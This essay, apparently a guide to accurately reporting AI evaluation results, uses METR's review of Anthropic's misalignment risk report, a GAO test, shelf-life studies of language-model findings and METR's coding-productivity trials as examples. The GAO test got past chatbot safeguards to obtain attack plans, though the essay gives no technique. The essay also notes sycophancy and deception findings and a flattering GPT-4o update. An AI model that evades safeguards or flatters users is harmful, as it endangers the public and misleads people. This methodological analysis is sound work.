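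METR's doubt about the methods also matters because a "low" rating is weak evidence if the assessment would probably have given it even when the risk was high. To take invented numbers, suppose an assessment would rate the risk "low" 95% of the time if it were low and 80% of the time if it were high. A "low" rating would then multiply the odds that the risk is low by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so someone who began at even odds would end up only 54% confident that it is low. A reassuring assessment should therefore come with evidence that it would have given a higher rating if the risk had been high.

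Readers also need to know what the reviewers could see. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's check. Some examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

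METR had much more access when it reviewed another section of the same report, on AI systems doing AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It added that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. "METR agreed with Anthropic" would be true of both reviews but would omit the most useful finding in each.

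A fair summary of the October review would be, "METR's best guess, based on Anthropic's internal report, is that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because of limits on what the models could do. METR does not think the report comes close to confidently ruling out misalignment."

### Whether safeguards "failed"

One verb can also change how readers understand a safety test. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two platforms produced information for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that safeguards on all four responded, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account. GAO's investigators got past them every time and had attack plans in under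 12 hours. They used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the information was feasible.

News reports described this sequence differently. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) says in its summary that the safeguards "failed to prevent" investigators from developing plans, while the summary of *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) says that investigators "could bypass safeguards".

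The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of coverage by 11 outlets, traces part of their disagreement to GAO. In its written report, GAO described safeguards that responded before investigators got around them, but GAO's Kevin Walsh said publicly that the safeguards "failed" in "our single test of each of these companies".

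Both "failed" and "bypassed" are defensible descriptions of the safeguards. They failed if their purpose was to keep this information from a determined user. But "failed" on its own suggests that they did nothing, and a reader may conclude that anyone who asks will get a plan. "Bypassed" implies some resistance, though it can make the outcome sound less serious than it was. The writer can report both that the safeguards offered some resistance and that the tester got past them.

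Neither word gives a success rate. GAO tested each platform once, and one success in one attempt is compatible with any rate above about 5%, at 95% confidence. Pooling the four attempts wouldn't give a rate for any one platform, since the platforms and the planned attacks differed. Readers also can't use the tests to rank the companies, and GAO didn't disclose which platform produced which plan.

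The headline "Generative AI can plan attacks" is better supported than most claims about AI in general, because one confirmed example is enough to show that AI can do something, and GAO had four. A claim that AI makes attacks more likely would need more evidence. GAO notes that the information wasn't new and that the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved, an evaluator would have to compare people doing the same planning with and without the platforms. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

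A short news item could still be accurate: "GAO tested four popular chatbots once each in spring 2026. Safeguards on all four responded, but in under 12 hours investigators got past them and obtained feasible plans for attacks. The tests do not show how often other people would succeed, or whether the companies' current safeguards would stop them."

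## Separating claims about tested systems from claims about future ones

GAO's investigators got attack plans from chatbots in spring 2026, and GAO published the result in November. The companies could have changed their safeguards by then, so readers couldn't tell whether the chatbots would still provide such plans. Most evaluations have this problem because testing, writing and review take time. According to *When Technology Outruns Science*, language models have a median age of 474 days when a study comparing them is published.

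### Four claims about time

Someone who reports that a model failed could be making any of four claims, each covering a different period. A dated claim states what one version did when someone tested it. A current claim is about the systems people can use today. A forecast is about systems that don't exist yet. An impossibility claim is that no system of a certain kind could ever do the task. The table applies these claims to M, the invented model that answered 72% of 200 tax-law questions correctly.

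| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dated | In November 2026, this version of M answered 72% correctly | A full record of the test | An error in the test or the record |
| Current | Today's best models get about a quarter of such questions wrong | A recent test of several of the best models available | Much better scores from those models |
| Forecast | The next version of M will still get a fifth wrong | Results from several past versions, a reason to expect the trend to continue, and a margin of error | The next version's score |
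| Impossibility | No language model can ever be reliable on tax law | A proof whose premises hold for every such model | One reliable model |

A claim that states when a system was tested doesn't go out of date, but a writer can turn it into a claim about the present by changing the subject and tense. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) compares the statement that GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024 with the statement that large language models score 68%. The experiment may be sound, but it supports only the statement about GPT-4o.

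*The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) discusses a PLOS One paper from April 2026 which concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner does not object to the design or the results, and the researchers acknowledge the limitation in their discussion section. They could have avoided the overly broad claim by naming GPT-4o in the conclusion instead of referring to generative AI.

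A current claim may need a new test even if the model's name hasn't changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide whether to fund startups and what amount to put in. Only the founders' gender, origin and university varied. Facchini ran the audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in total. A year later, the same model under the same identifier had a significantly different pattern of bias. With so many requests, even a small change can be statistically significant, so an organisation deciding whether to repeat its own audit should look at the size of the change.

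### How long findings about language models last

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how well findings hold for newer models. The two Stanford researchers took 50 widely cited findings about language models, on subjects from cultural bias to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). They repeated each experiment on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. These included large and small models, and only some had weights that anyone can download.

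For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with the models' release dates. They then compared the line's value on 30 September 2026 with the effect in the original paper. The result is a relative effect size, *e*, which is 1 if the effect is as strong as in the paper and 0 if it has disappeared. They call a finding expired if *e* is 0.2 or less.

| Verdict | Number of findings | Examples |
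| --- | --- | --- |
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing citations, abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Trouble with questions that combine two facts, social biases, preferring longer answers when judging, inventing names of software packages |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | See below |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Preferring their own answers when judging, praising whatever the user prefers, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

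The 11 findings that persisted or strengthened mostly concern preferences and judgement, while the expired ones are mostly failures at tasks that newer models can do. One plausible reason is that developers can easily train a model on tasks with a checkable answer, such as counting letters, but have no answer key for how much praise an essay deserves. But six of the 11 findings on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception expired, nearly the same share as for reasoning (five of nine).

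A fault can persist after the finding about it has "expired". In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. If the effect is the share of fake citations, the finding expires when that share falls to 11%. At that rate, a review with 20 references would still contain about two fake ones. The newest models do much better. Queen and Zou found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, but that some other models still did. The verdict depends on the trend across the whole panel, so a finding can expire while the fault remains strong in the model someone uses.

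The lifespans of findings are also easy to misreport. The Russian journalist Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, writes that the 50 findings date from late 2022 to late 2025 and that the effects that vanished took about 16 months on average. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within six weeks of the paper that described this, but a stereotype of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years. The 16-month average leaves out the 28 findings that haven't expired, because nobody knows how long they will last. The article also reports that about 60% of the effects were still visible two years after publication, so the typical finding lasts longer than two years.

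Queen and Zou's main result is that within 15 months, most of the claims no longer held or had become substantially weaker. Turner writes in a subtitle that most claims about language models don't hold up a few months after publication. That treats weakened findings as false, and "a few months" is much less than 15.

### Why famous findings may be unusual

We can't estimate from Queen and Zou's study what share of all findings about language models have expired, because they chose widely cited findings, which may age differently from the rest. If 22 of 50 findings drawn at random from the whole field had expired, the share for the field would probably be between 31% and 58%.

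Developers are more likely to know about and work on a famous fault. Axios reports that companies seem eager to train their models in response to criticism. An obscure weakness, such as trouble reading tax tables, may last longer because nobody has complained about it. Famous prompts also circulate online, where developers may collect them as training data. A model could then learn how many times "r" appears in "strawberry" without getting better at counting letters, and the fault would look fixed if the original prompts were rerun. New prompts of the same kind would show whether the model had actually improved.

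Striking results attract citations, and some are striking partly by luck. If a small experiment happened to exaggerate an effect, a repeat would probably find a smaller one even on the same model. This would make famous findings expire faster than ordinary ones. But researchers may also keep citing a finding because it keeps turning out to be true, which would make famous findings last longer. The study can't show which influence is stronger, so its 44% expiry rate applies only to the 50 findings it examined, not to AI research in general.

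### The Oxford study of health advice

An Oxford University study found that AI often gave people wrong health advice. Axios used it as an example of outdated research, citing the technology columnist Kevin Roose, who pointed out that participants had used only three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. By the time Axios published the article, OpenAI had upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

Roose's point is a good argument against using the study to say how often today's chatbots give wrong advice. It doesn't affect the claim about how those three models and the people using them did at the time of the study. It also doesn't show that newer models would have avoided the errors. Axios reports that most of the wrong advice resulted from how people asked their questions. If someone with chest pain doesn't mention that it spreads to the left arm, a model with more medical knowledge still lacks that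 fact.

An invented example shows why the cause matters. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice in 90% of cases when the user provides all the important facts, and in 40% when the user doesn't. If half of users provide them, the chatbot would be right 65% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4). A successor that knows more medicine might be right in 98% of the fully described cases, but that would raise the total only to 69%. If the old chatbot instead learned to ask follow-up questions, and so got the important facts from 90% of users, it would be right 85% of the time.

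A better model might therefore solve the problem, but only if it is better at getting information out of people or at coping without it. Higher scores on medical exams wouldn't show this, because an exam question usually supplies the facts. Evaluators would need to give a new model to people like those in the study and let them describe their problems in their own words. They could also give the model the complete cases directly. If it did much better that way, that would show that the conversation was still causing the failures.

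Iacono distinguishes claims about AI performance from findings about people. A single new release can change accuracy scores and rankings, while findings about people, such as how they learn from AI or how much they trust it, often last longer. Iacono adds that the model is still part of what these studies test. People may give fuller answers to a chatbot that asks good questions, so their behaviour can change when the product does.

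### Assuming that the next model will fix it

People who know that old findings expire can make the opposite mistake of dismissing every reported fault as temporary. In Queen and Zou's study, 28 of the 50 effects still had more than a fifth of their original strength in September 2026, and three had grown. The effects that did expire took more than a year on average, and a company may release several models in that time. It is therefore safer to predict that some later model will fix a fault than that the next one will, but the safer prediction is less useful to an office that has to choose a system now.

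Facchini also tested the successors of models that providers had retired. The successors had the same bias, but its size and form differed significantly. An organisation that had corrected for the old model's bias, for instance by raising some founders' scores by a fixed amount, could have made the wrong correction after the upgrade. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models has the bias and that it persists. The experiment supports this for investment decisions by five providers' models over 13 months, but a claim about every language model would need more evidence.

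An upgrade can also introduce a fault or make one worse. Губайловский recalls that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that the chatbot praised any idea they had, even a harmful one. The company admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate ratings in training. If people rate flattery highly, more training on those ratings will produce more flattery. Anyone predicting that a fault will disappear should therefore check whether the developer's training discourages or rewards it.

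A retest can make a fault look fixed when nothing has improved. Suppose a model, M, has a 72% chance of getting each question right on each try. An evaluator gives the 56 questions M got wrong to its successor, which answers 40 of them correctly. M itself would be expected to get about 40 right on a second try (56 × 0.72), so this result doesn't show that the successor is better. The evaluator should run both models several times on the same questions, including some that M originally got right.

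### Forecasts from trends

METR, the organisation that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. From this it estimates the length of task that each model has a 50% chance of completing. These lengths have grown roughly exponentially with the models' release dates. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than much real work and that the estimate for any one model is uncertain. A length of eight hours means that the model fails about half of the tasks that would take a person eight hours, so it doesn't show that the model can safely work alone for a day.

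An exponential forecast depends heavily on the growth rate. If the length is *L* now and doubles every *d* months, it will be *L* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. For an invented model that starts at eight hours, the length will reach 64 hours in a year if it doubles every four months, and about 26 hours if it doubles every seven. After two years, the forecasts are 512 hours and about 86 hours. Past results might fit both rates reasonably well, so a forecast should give a range that widens with time.

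The same applies to a forecast for M. Suppose its last three versions scored 60%, 66% and 72%, each on a separate random sample of 200 questions from the same source. A straight line through these scores predicts 78% for the next version. Even if progress does follow a straight line, chance variation in which questions were sampled gives that prediction a 95% range of about 68% to 88%. The trend also can't continue for long, since the line would pass 100% at the fifth new version.

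That range leaves out the most important uncertainty, whether the trend will continue. The developer might change its training method, make the next version smaller and cheaper, or concentrate on something other than tax. A forecaster can test a forecasting method by hiding the latest version's score and predicting it from the earlier ones. Three versions allow only one such check, and a poor method could easily pass it. A forecast from so few points is still worth publishing if it comes with the data and a plan to check it, because readers can later see whether it was right.

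### Claims that no system ever could

An impossibility claim covers systems that nobody has built, so no number of failed tests can establish it. It needs an argument from premises true of every system in the class to the conclusion that none of them can show the behaviour in question. Bowman discusses a famous attempt from 2020, in which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that training a system only to predict text exposes it only to the form of language, and so "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

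Bowman finds the argument convincing under some definitions of "meaning", but not all. If meaning is the relation between language and a reality outside it, a system that encounters only language has no access to meaning. But this doesn't predict how well the system will perform tasks that consist entirely of language. Bowman gives the example of a translation program that uses a rich internal model of the world to interpret sentences. If the program built that model from text alone, by this definition it works without meaning, however good its translations are.

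The premise also limits the argument to systems trained only on text. Bowman points out that the argument doesn't support strong predictions about models that later learn to label texts, or that train on images as well as language.

Other researchers cited Bender and Koller's argument as if it were about performance. Utama and colleagues cited it to support the claim that large models succeed at language tasks by exploiting biased patterns in the data, not through better understanding. That claim is about what particular models do, so it needs experiments on those models. Jang and Lukasiewicz correctly reported the conclusion that a model can't learn meaning from form alone, but used it to motivate a new training technique that still relied on form alone. If the argument is right, their technique can't provide what is missing. Any improvement in performance would mean the technique solved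 a different problem from the one Bender and Koller described.

A reader can check an impossibility claim by asking which systems its premises cover and whether its conclusion is about behaviour. The conclusion of the counting argument about the Tower of Hanoi is about behaviour, and its premises cover every model with the same output limit, including future ones, but not a system that gives its answer in parts.

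Writers often say that models "can't" do a task when they only mean that every model so far has failed. A single success can refute "can't", as happened when newer models learned to count letters. "No model we tested could do this" is about as short and stays true if a later model succeeds.

### Putting an expiry date on results

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, propose that every evaluation result should carry a statement of its scope, a grade for the strength of its evidence, and an expiry date. Results with stronger evidence would last longer. Labels from paid online workers might be valid for weeks, a controlled study with human judges for months, and a mathematical proof indefinitely. When a result expires, its reliability would drop to a minimum that means "uncertain, not disproved", and anyone who still wanted to rely on it would have to repeat the test.

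The proposal is useful because an old score on a leaderboard looks like a new one. Gilda and Gilda cite evidence that fixed test sets become unreliable after six to twelve months, as their questions leak into training data. Their default for expired results is also sensible. If a finding that M makes dangerous errors has expired, the office doesn't know whether M's successor makes them too, so it should keep checking the work until someone has tested the successor.

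The weak point is choosing the date. Gilda and Gilda do not test their periods on a large scale, and they leave the question of how fast results decay to future work. They base the period on the strength of the evidence, but claims about current systems go out of date because the systems change. The quality of a study does not affect how fast that happens. A rigorous trial of a chatbot can stop being relevant to current products within weeks if the company replaces the model. A proof that a program is secure remains correct for the version it covers, but it may not apply to the next one.

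A rough check against the shelf-life study suggests that no single time limit would have worked well for all 50 findings. Discarding findings after two years would have thrown out about three whose effects were still visible for every two whose effects had gone. A shorter limit would have discarded more findings that were still true, yet even a few months would have been too long for the finding about simple arithmetic.

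Gilda and Gilda recognise that teams might rerun a benchmark just to renew the date. They answer that a rerun renews a result only at its existing grade, so repeating a weak test can't turn it into strong evidence. This limits the problem, but a leaderboard could still fill up with weak results that look recent.

Events are a better guide than dates to when a claim needs review. Iacono suggests reviewing it when the developer releases a major successor, retires the tested model, or changes its tools. A fixed review date could be another trigger. Iacono also suggests that authors add a short note when a journal accepts their paper, listing what has changed since the test. In 40 papers and reports from the year to July 2026, chosen for variety, Iacono found clear evidence in only three that any of the tests had been repeated on a successor. Repeating every test after each release would take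 too many resources, so Iacono recommends rerunning only a small set of important cases chosen in advance. Nobody has yet shown that such small reruns predict the results of full ones.

Companies control many of these events. Facchini found that providers change and retire models as they see fit, with zero to six months' notice. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports losing access to four of the eight model variants in one comparison about a month after measuring them. An evaluator who waits for an expiry date may be unable to compare the old model directly with its successor because the old one is gone. It is safer to save every answer during the original test and to run the successor as soon as it appears, while both models are still available.

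### Wording the four claims

These sentences use invented results for M and keep the four claims apart:

- Dated claim: "From 9 to 11 November 2026, M (version 2026-09-15), without tools, answered 144 of 200 tax-law questions correctly."
- Current claim: "In the first week of December 2026, we gave the same 200 questions to the five most capable models on sale. They scored between 88% and 95%, so M's result is not typical of the best models now available. We will test again when any of the five developers releases a major new model."
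- Forecast: "M's last three versions scored 60%, 66% and 72% on separate samples of questions. If that trend continues, the next version will score about 78%, and sampling error alone makes anything from 68% to 88% plausible. The developer may change its methods, so the office should keep reviewing M's work until we have tested the new version."
- Impossibility claim: "A model that has no search tool, and receives no documents, cannot look up a tax rate that parliament set after the model's training ended. It can only guess. This is true of every such model, however capable, but not of a system that can search."

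## Writing the title, summary and main chart

Each of these claims about M needs a sentence or two to state its limits, but a headline has room for only about a dozen words, and many people read no further. Before METR published its 2025 trial of AI coding tools, its staff thought the main chart might spread widely and that many or most viewers would look at nothing else.

It is better for authors to write short versions of their results themselves, even though every short version leaves something out. METR argues in its account of how it presented the trial that people find summaries very useful, so if the authors don't write them, someone else probably will, with less knowledge of the study and perhaps less care. METR therefore tries to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to the full paper.

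### METR's trial of AI coding tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. A random draw decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

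In METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. For a task that takes two hours without AI, that is about 23 extra minutes, with a plausible range from 2 to 47. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24% before they started, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

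A short version can easily get the 19% wrong. It measures extra time, and someone who takes 1.19 hours over an hour's work gets about 16% less done per hour (1 − 1/1.19), not 19% less. Becker and colleagues also adjusted the figure because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take without AI. A chart of the raw averages, which differ by 34%, would have made the slowdown look much larger.

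The trial also compared tasks on which developers could use AI with tasks on which they couldn't. Developers used no AI in about 16% of the recordings that the researchers checked from tasks where it was allowed, so "when developers could use AI" is more accurate than "when developers used AI".

The lower end of the interval is close to zero, and it might be lower still for a claim about other developers. Becker and colleagues got a somewhat wider interval when they also accounted for which developers had taken part.

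### What the trial gives no evidence for

Becker and colleagues list six conclusions that their trial doesn't support:

- AI does not speed up many or most software developers.
- AI does not speed up people in other kinds of work.
- AI systems in the near future will not speed up developers in this setting.
- No better way of using existing AI systems would speed up developers in this setting.
- Developers with much more experience of AI tools would not become faster.
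- AI did not speed up these developers on any tasks.

Each of these goes beyond the trial in a different way. The first extends the result from 16 people to a whole profession, and the last extends it from an average to every task. AI did not slow the developers down on tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of the time. There was also some evidence that developers lost more time on tasks they knew well, so AI might still help people who are new to a project.

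A list like this is useful to anyone writing about the study, but it is in an appendix, where few people will see it. The introduction covers some of the same points. Authors who write such a list could use the abstract to rule out the one or two misreadings they most expect. For this trial, the most likely misreadings were that AI slows down programmers in general and that it will continue to do so.

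### "AI slows down developers" or "developers overestimate speedup"

METR could have led with either the finding that AI had slowed the developers down or the finding that they had overestimated how much it would help them.

The evidence that developers overestimated their time savings was stronger than the evidence that they slowed down. They believed they had saved 20% of their time. The slowdown could have been as small as 2%, but even then their estimate would have been off by 22 percentage points. METR also expected the overestimate to hold in more settings, and suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for later models.

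It nevertheless decided to feature the slowdown. The staff were confident they had measured a real effect in the trial, and "developers overestimate speedup" wouldn't have made that effect clear. Someone who expects AI to save 24% of their time and saves 10% has also overestimated the speedup, but still works faster.

Authors who emphasise the lesson they believe in pass on their own biases. Many METR researchers, for example, thought that AI was already impressive and advancing quickly, and METR had recently published evidence that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. If the researchers were overestimating AI, playing down the slowdown would have spread their mistake. But if authors report only the data, hurried readers will misunderstand it in predictable ways.

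METR doesn't think any single strategy works in every case, but its decision suggests a reasonable rule: authors can use their judgement about which limits to stress, but shouldn't hide the main result because they don't expect it to last. They could also draft the title before they have any data, with a gap for the result, as in "AI tools changed the time experienced developers took by __%." Authors who would have been happy to report a speedup in that title then can't easily switch to a title about overconfidence when they find a slowdown.

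For the title of its main chart, METR started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added as much context as it could to the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size and complexity of the projects, and the number of developers and tasks. METR had first considered reusing the paper's title, but that title gives only the topic, so viewers would have had to draw their own conclusion.

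METR had learned to do this from an earlier paper on the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It had meant the paper's claims to cover only software tasks that a program can score, but many people took them to cover all tasks. METR had discussed this limit at length in the paper, but later wished it had also been clearer in shorter pieces such as the blog post.

### How the result travelled

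*Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025), a blog post, quotes METR's short web summary of the trial. METR writes that developers who use AI tools take 19% longer and adds, "AI makes them slower." In the next sentence, it calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. Another blogger reused METR's words as the title of a post, *AI makes them slower* (2025). The title doesn't specify who "them" is, and its present tense doesn't limit the claim to early-2025 AI. The blogger had read the study carefully and thought the real lesson was the gap between perceived and measured productivity, but people who saw only the title would not have learned that.

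Some news headlines kept more of the scope. Reuters' *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds* limits the claim to a group, although the present tense makes the effect sound permanent. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) uses "can", which one sound trial is enough to support. The Register's headline had neither limit. A post on a Bucknell University website repeats that headline, *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*, and recommends the study to chief executives who hope to shrink their workforces with AI. The trial is weak evidence on whether they can, since it covered 16 people working on projects they already knew well.

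### A follow-up and a confusing minus sign

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time per task when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate is 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include no effect.

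METR warns that the data are unreliable for reasons the intervals don't cover. In its surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. Other developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to keep people. Some who stayed worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to report how long each task had taken.

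This kind of selection can hide all the time that AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them but cuts the other four to half an hour each, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds those four tasks from the experiment, it will find no saving, and adding more developers who do the same won't correct the error.

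METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup. It believes AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. METR includes this uncertainty in its one-sentence summary, where it describes a speedup from the AI tools of late 2025 as likely but adds that selection effects hide its true size.

People still misreported the −18%, in opposite directions. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrects claims that METR had published new research showing an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for the original developers as "essentially unchanged", when it had moved from 19% more time to 18% less. The reviewers may have read −18% as a slowdown.

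METR describes the result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown because that is what a negative speedup would normally mean. "18% less time" would have been clearer. Other people reverse the signs. In *METR AI productivity*, one of the developers from the first trial writes that tasks took 19% longer but gives the interval as roughly −40% to −2%. Reports should also distinguish time saved from productivity, since someone who needs 18% less time can do about 22% more work per hour (1/0.82 = 1.22).

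### Whether careful wording reaches the public

Authors may doubt that journalists will repeat their careful wording. The best evidence on this comes from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. When a study had found only a correlation, 33% of press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper. For example, a paper might report that people who drink wine have higher rates of cancer, while the release states that wine raises the risk.

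When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. The exaggerated releases were little or no more likely to get news coverage. News outlets covered 57% of them and 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found much the same pattern for releases from scientific journals. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 80% of news stories did too, compared with 26% when it didn't. Across both sets of releases, only about 14% of those on correlational research had a caveat about cause and effect, but the news was much more likely to include one when the release did. Caveats didn't noticeably reduce coverage.

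These comparisons can't show that the press release was responsible, because a scientist who exaggerates to the press office may also exaggerate to journalists in interviews. Adams, Challenger and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices (*Claims of causality in health news*, 2019). For some releases, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases" for a correlation. For others, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The rest got both or neither, and the press offices could reject any suggestion.

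The suggestions had little effect. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had suggested changes to the claims and in 52% when they hadn't. The suggestions also had no clear effect on the main claims in the stories or on the share of stories with a caveat. But the trial was a weak test of careful wording, because press offices were already using it. In the final press releases, 76% of headlines about observational studies were suitably cautious in the group with suggestions, compared with 70% in the group without.

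Adams and colleagues also compared news stories by what the press releases contained, and these differences were much larger. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release did and 32% of the time when it didn't. Causal statements appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one and in under 1% when it didn't. This comparison wasn't randomised, so other differences between the releases might explain part of the gap. But it's hard to see where most of the causal statements would have come from if not the releases.

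There was no sign that caution reduced news coverage. About 55% of releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful claims. The confidence interval includes a fall to about 46%, so a modest reduction is still possible.

The other 80% of stories left the statement out, so authors should put the most important limit inside the claim, where a journalist has to rewrite the sentence to remove it. "AI slowed 16 experienced developers in early 2025" is safer than "AI slows developers" followed by a caveat about the sample.

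This advice goes a little beyond the evidence, because Adams and colleagues studied only caution about cause and effect. METR's trial was randomised, so the rule tested in that study would have allowed a strong causal claim. METR's readers also needed to know which people and what period the claim covered. Adams and colleagues expect their results to apply to other kinds of caution, but note that nobody has confirmed this.

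Press offices may also respond to research on their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found less exaggeration of causal claims in press releases after the first Sumner study came out, though other changes between 2014 and 2015 could explain the drop.

### Summaries written by language models

Many people now get their summaries from a chatbot, which can remove limits that the authors carefully included. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

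- A generic drops the quantity or the group, as in "children like sweets", which leaves open whether some, most or all children do.
- A change from past to present tense turns what happened in a study into what happens in general. In one example, coffee that "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats became coffee that "does not significantly increase" them.
- A recommendation replaces a description, so that a diet that helped patients in a study becomes one that doctors should consider.

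By this measure, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked for a simple summary, the number rose to 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with LLaMA 3.3 70B. The Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made the problem worse overall. DeepSeek's total rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee tried only one such instruction, so a more specific one, such as "keep the past tense and name the group studied", might work better.

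The measure records how broad the wording is and doesn't test whether the evidence justifies it. A present-tense conclusion from a large, well-run trial may be reasonable. Testing also ended in March 2025, so the rates don't describe current models. The method is still useful because anyone can check a new summary for the same three changes. Checking by hand is better than having a model judge its own summary, since *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that models used as judges can favour their own output.

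Coverage of this study used broad wording too. Live Science's headline, *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, is a present-tense generic that leaves out the exception for Claude. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* is more accurate because it says "most", and six of the ten models did broaden conclusions significantly, but it gives no date. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generic sentences differently, so authors can't rely on readers to infer unstated limits.

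### Rewriting a headline, an abstract sentence and a chart title

The Register's headline on METR's trial was "AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster, study finds". A more accurate headline can be just as short:

> AI tools slowed experienced coders on familiar projects in early 2025, trial finds

This has the group, the setting and the date, and the past tense shows that it reports an event. It leaves out the developers' mistaken belief, which many people found the most interesting part. An editor who wants to include that belief could write, "Experienced coders thought AI sped them up in early 2025, but it slowed them down." That version doesn't mention that the developers were working on familiar projects, so the first sentence of the article should.

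The abstract sentence comes from Peters and Chin-Yee, who compared large language models (LLMs) with human authors and reported that "LLM summaries were nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalizations". The comparison covered only some of the ten models, and the human authors were experts writing for other experts, so they may have been more careful than most science writers.

"Five times more likely" is also a misreading of the statistic, an odds ratio of 4.85, which compares odds and not percentages. If 40% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, to take an invented figure, that odds ratio would put the models' share at about 76%, which is less than twice as high. A better sentence would be:

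> On 100 medical articles, summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek drew broad conclusions more often than summaries by experts writing for other experts (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

The authors could improve it further by giving the two percentages, which most readers will understand more easily than an odds ratio.

The chart title is "AI Slows Down Developers", the phrase from which METR began. A chart has more room than a headline because it can have a subtitle and labels:

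> **Title:** Experienced developers took 19% longer per task when they could use AI in early 2025
>
> **Subtitle:** METR's trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks on large open-source projects the developers knew well. They mostly used Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
>
> **Axis:** Change in time per task with AI (above zero = slower, below zero = faster)
>
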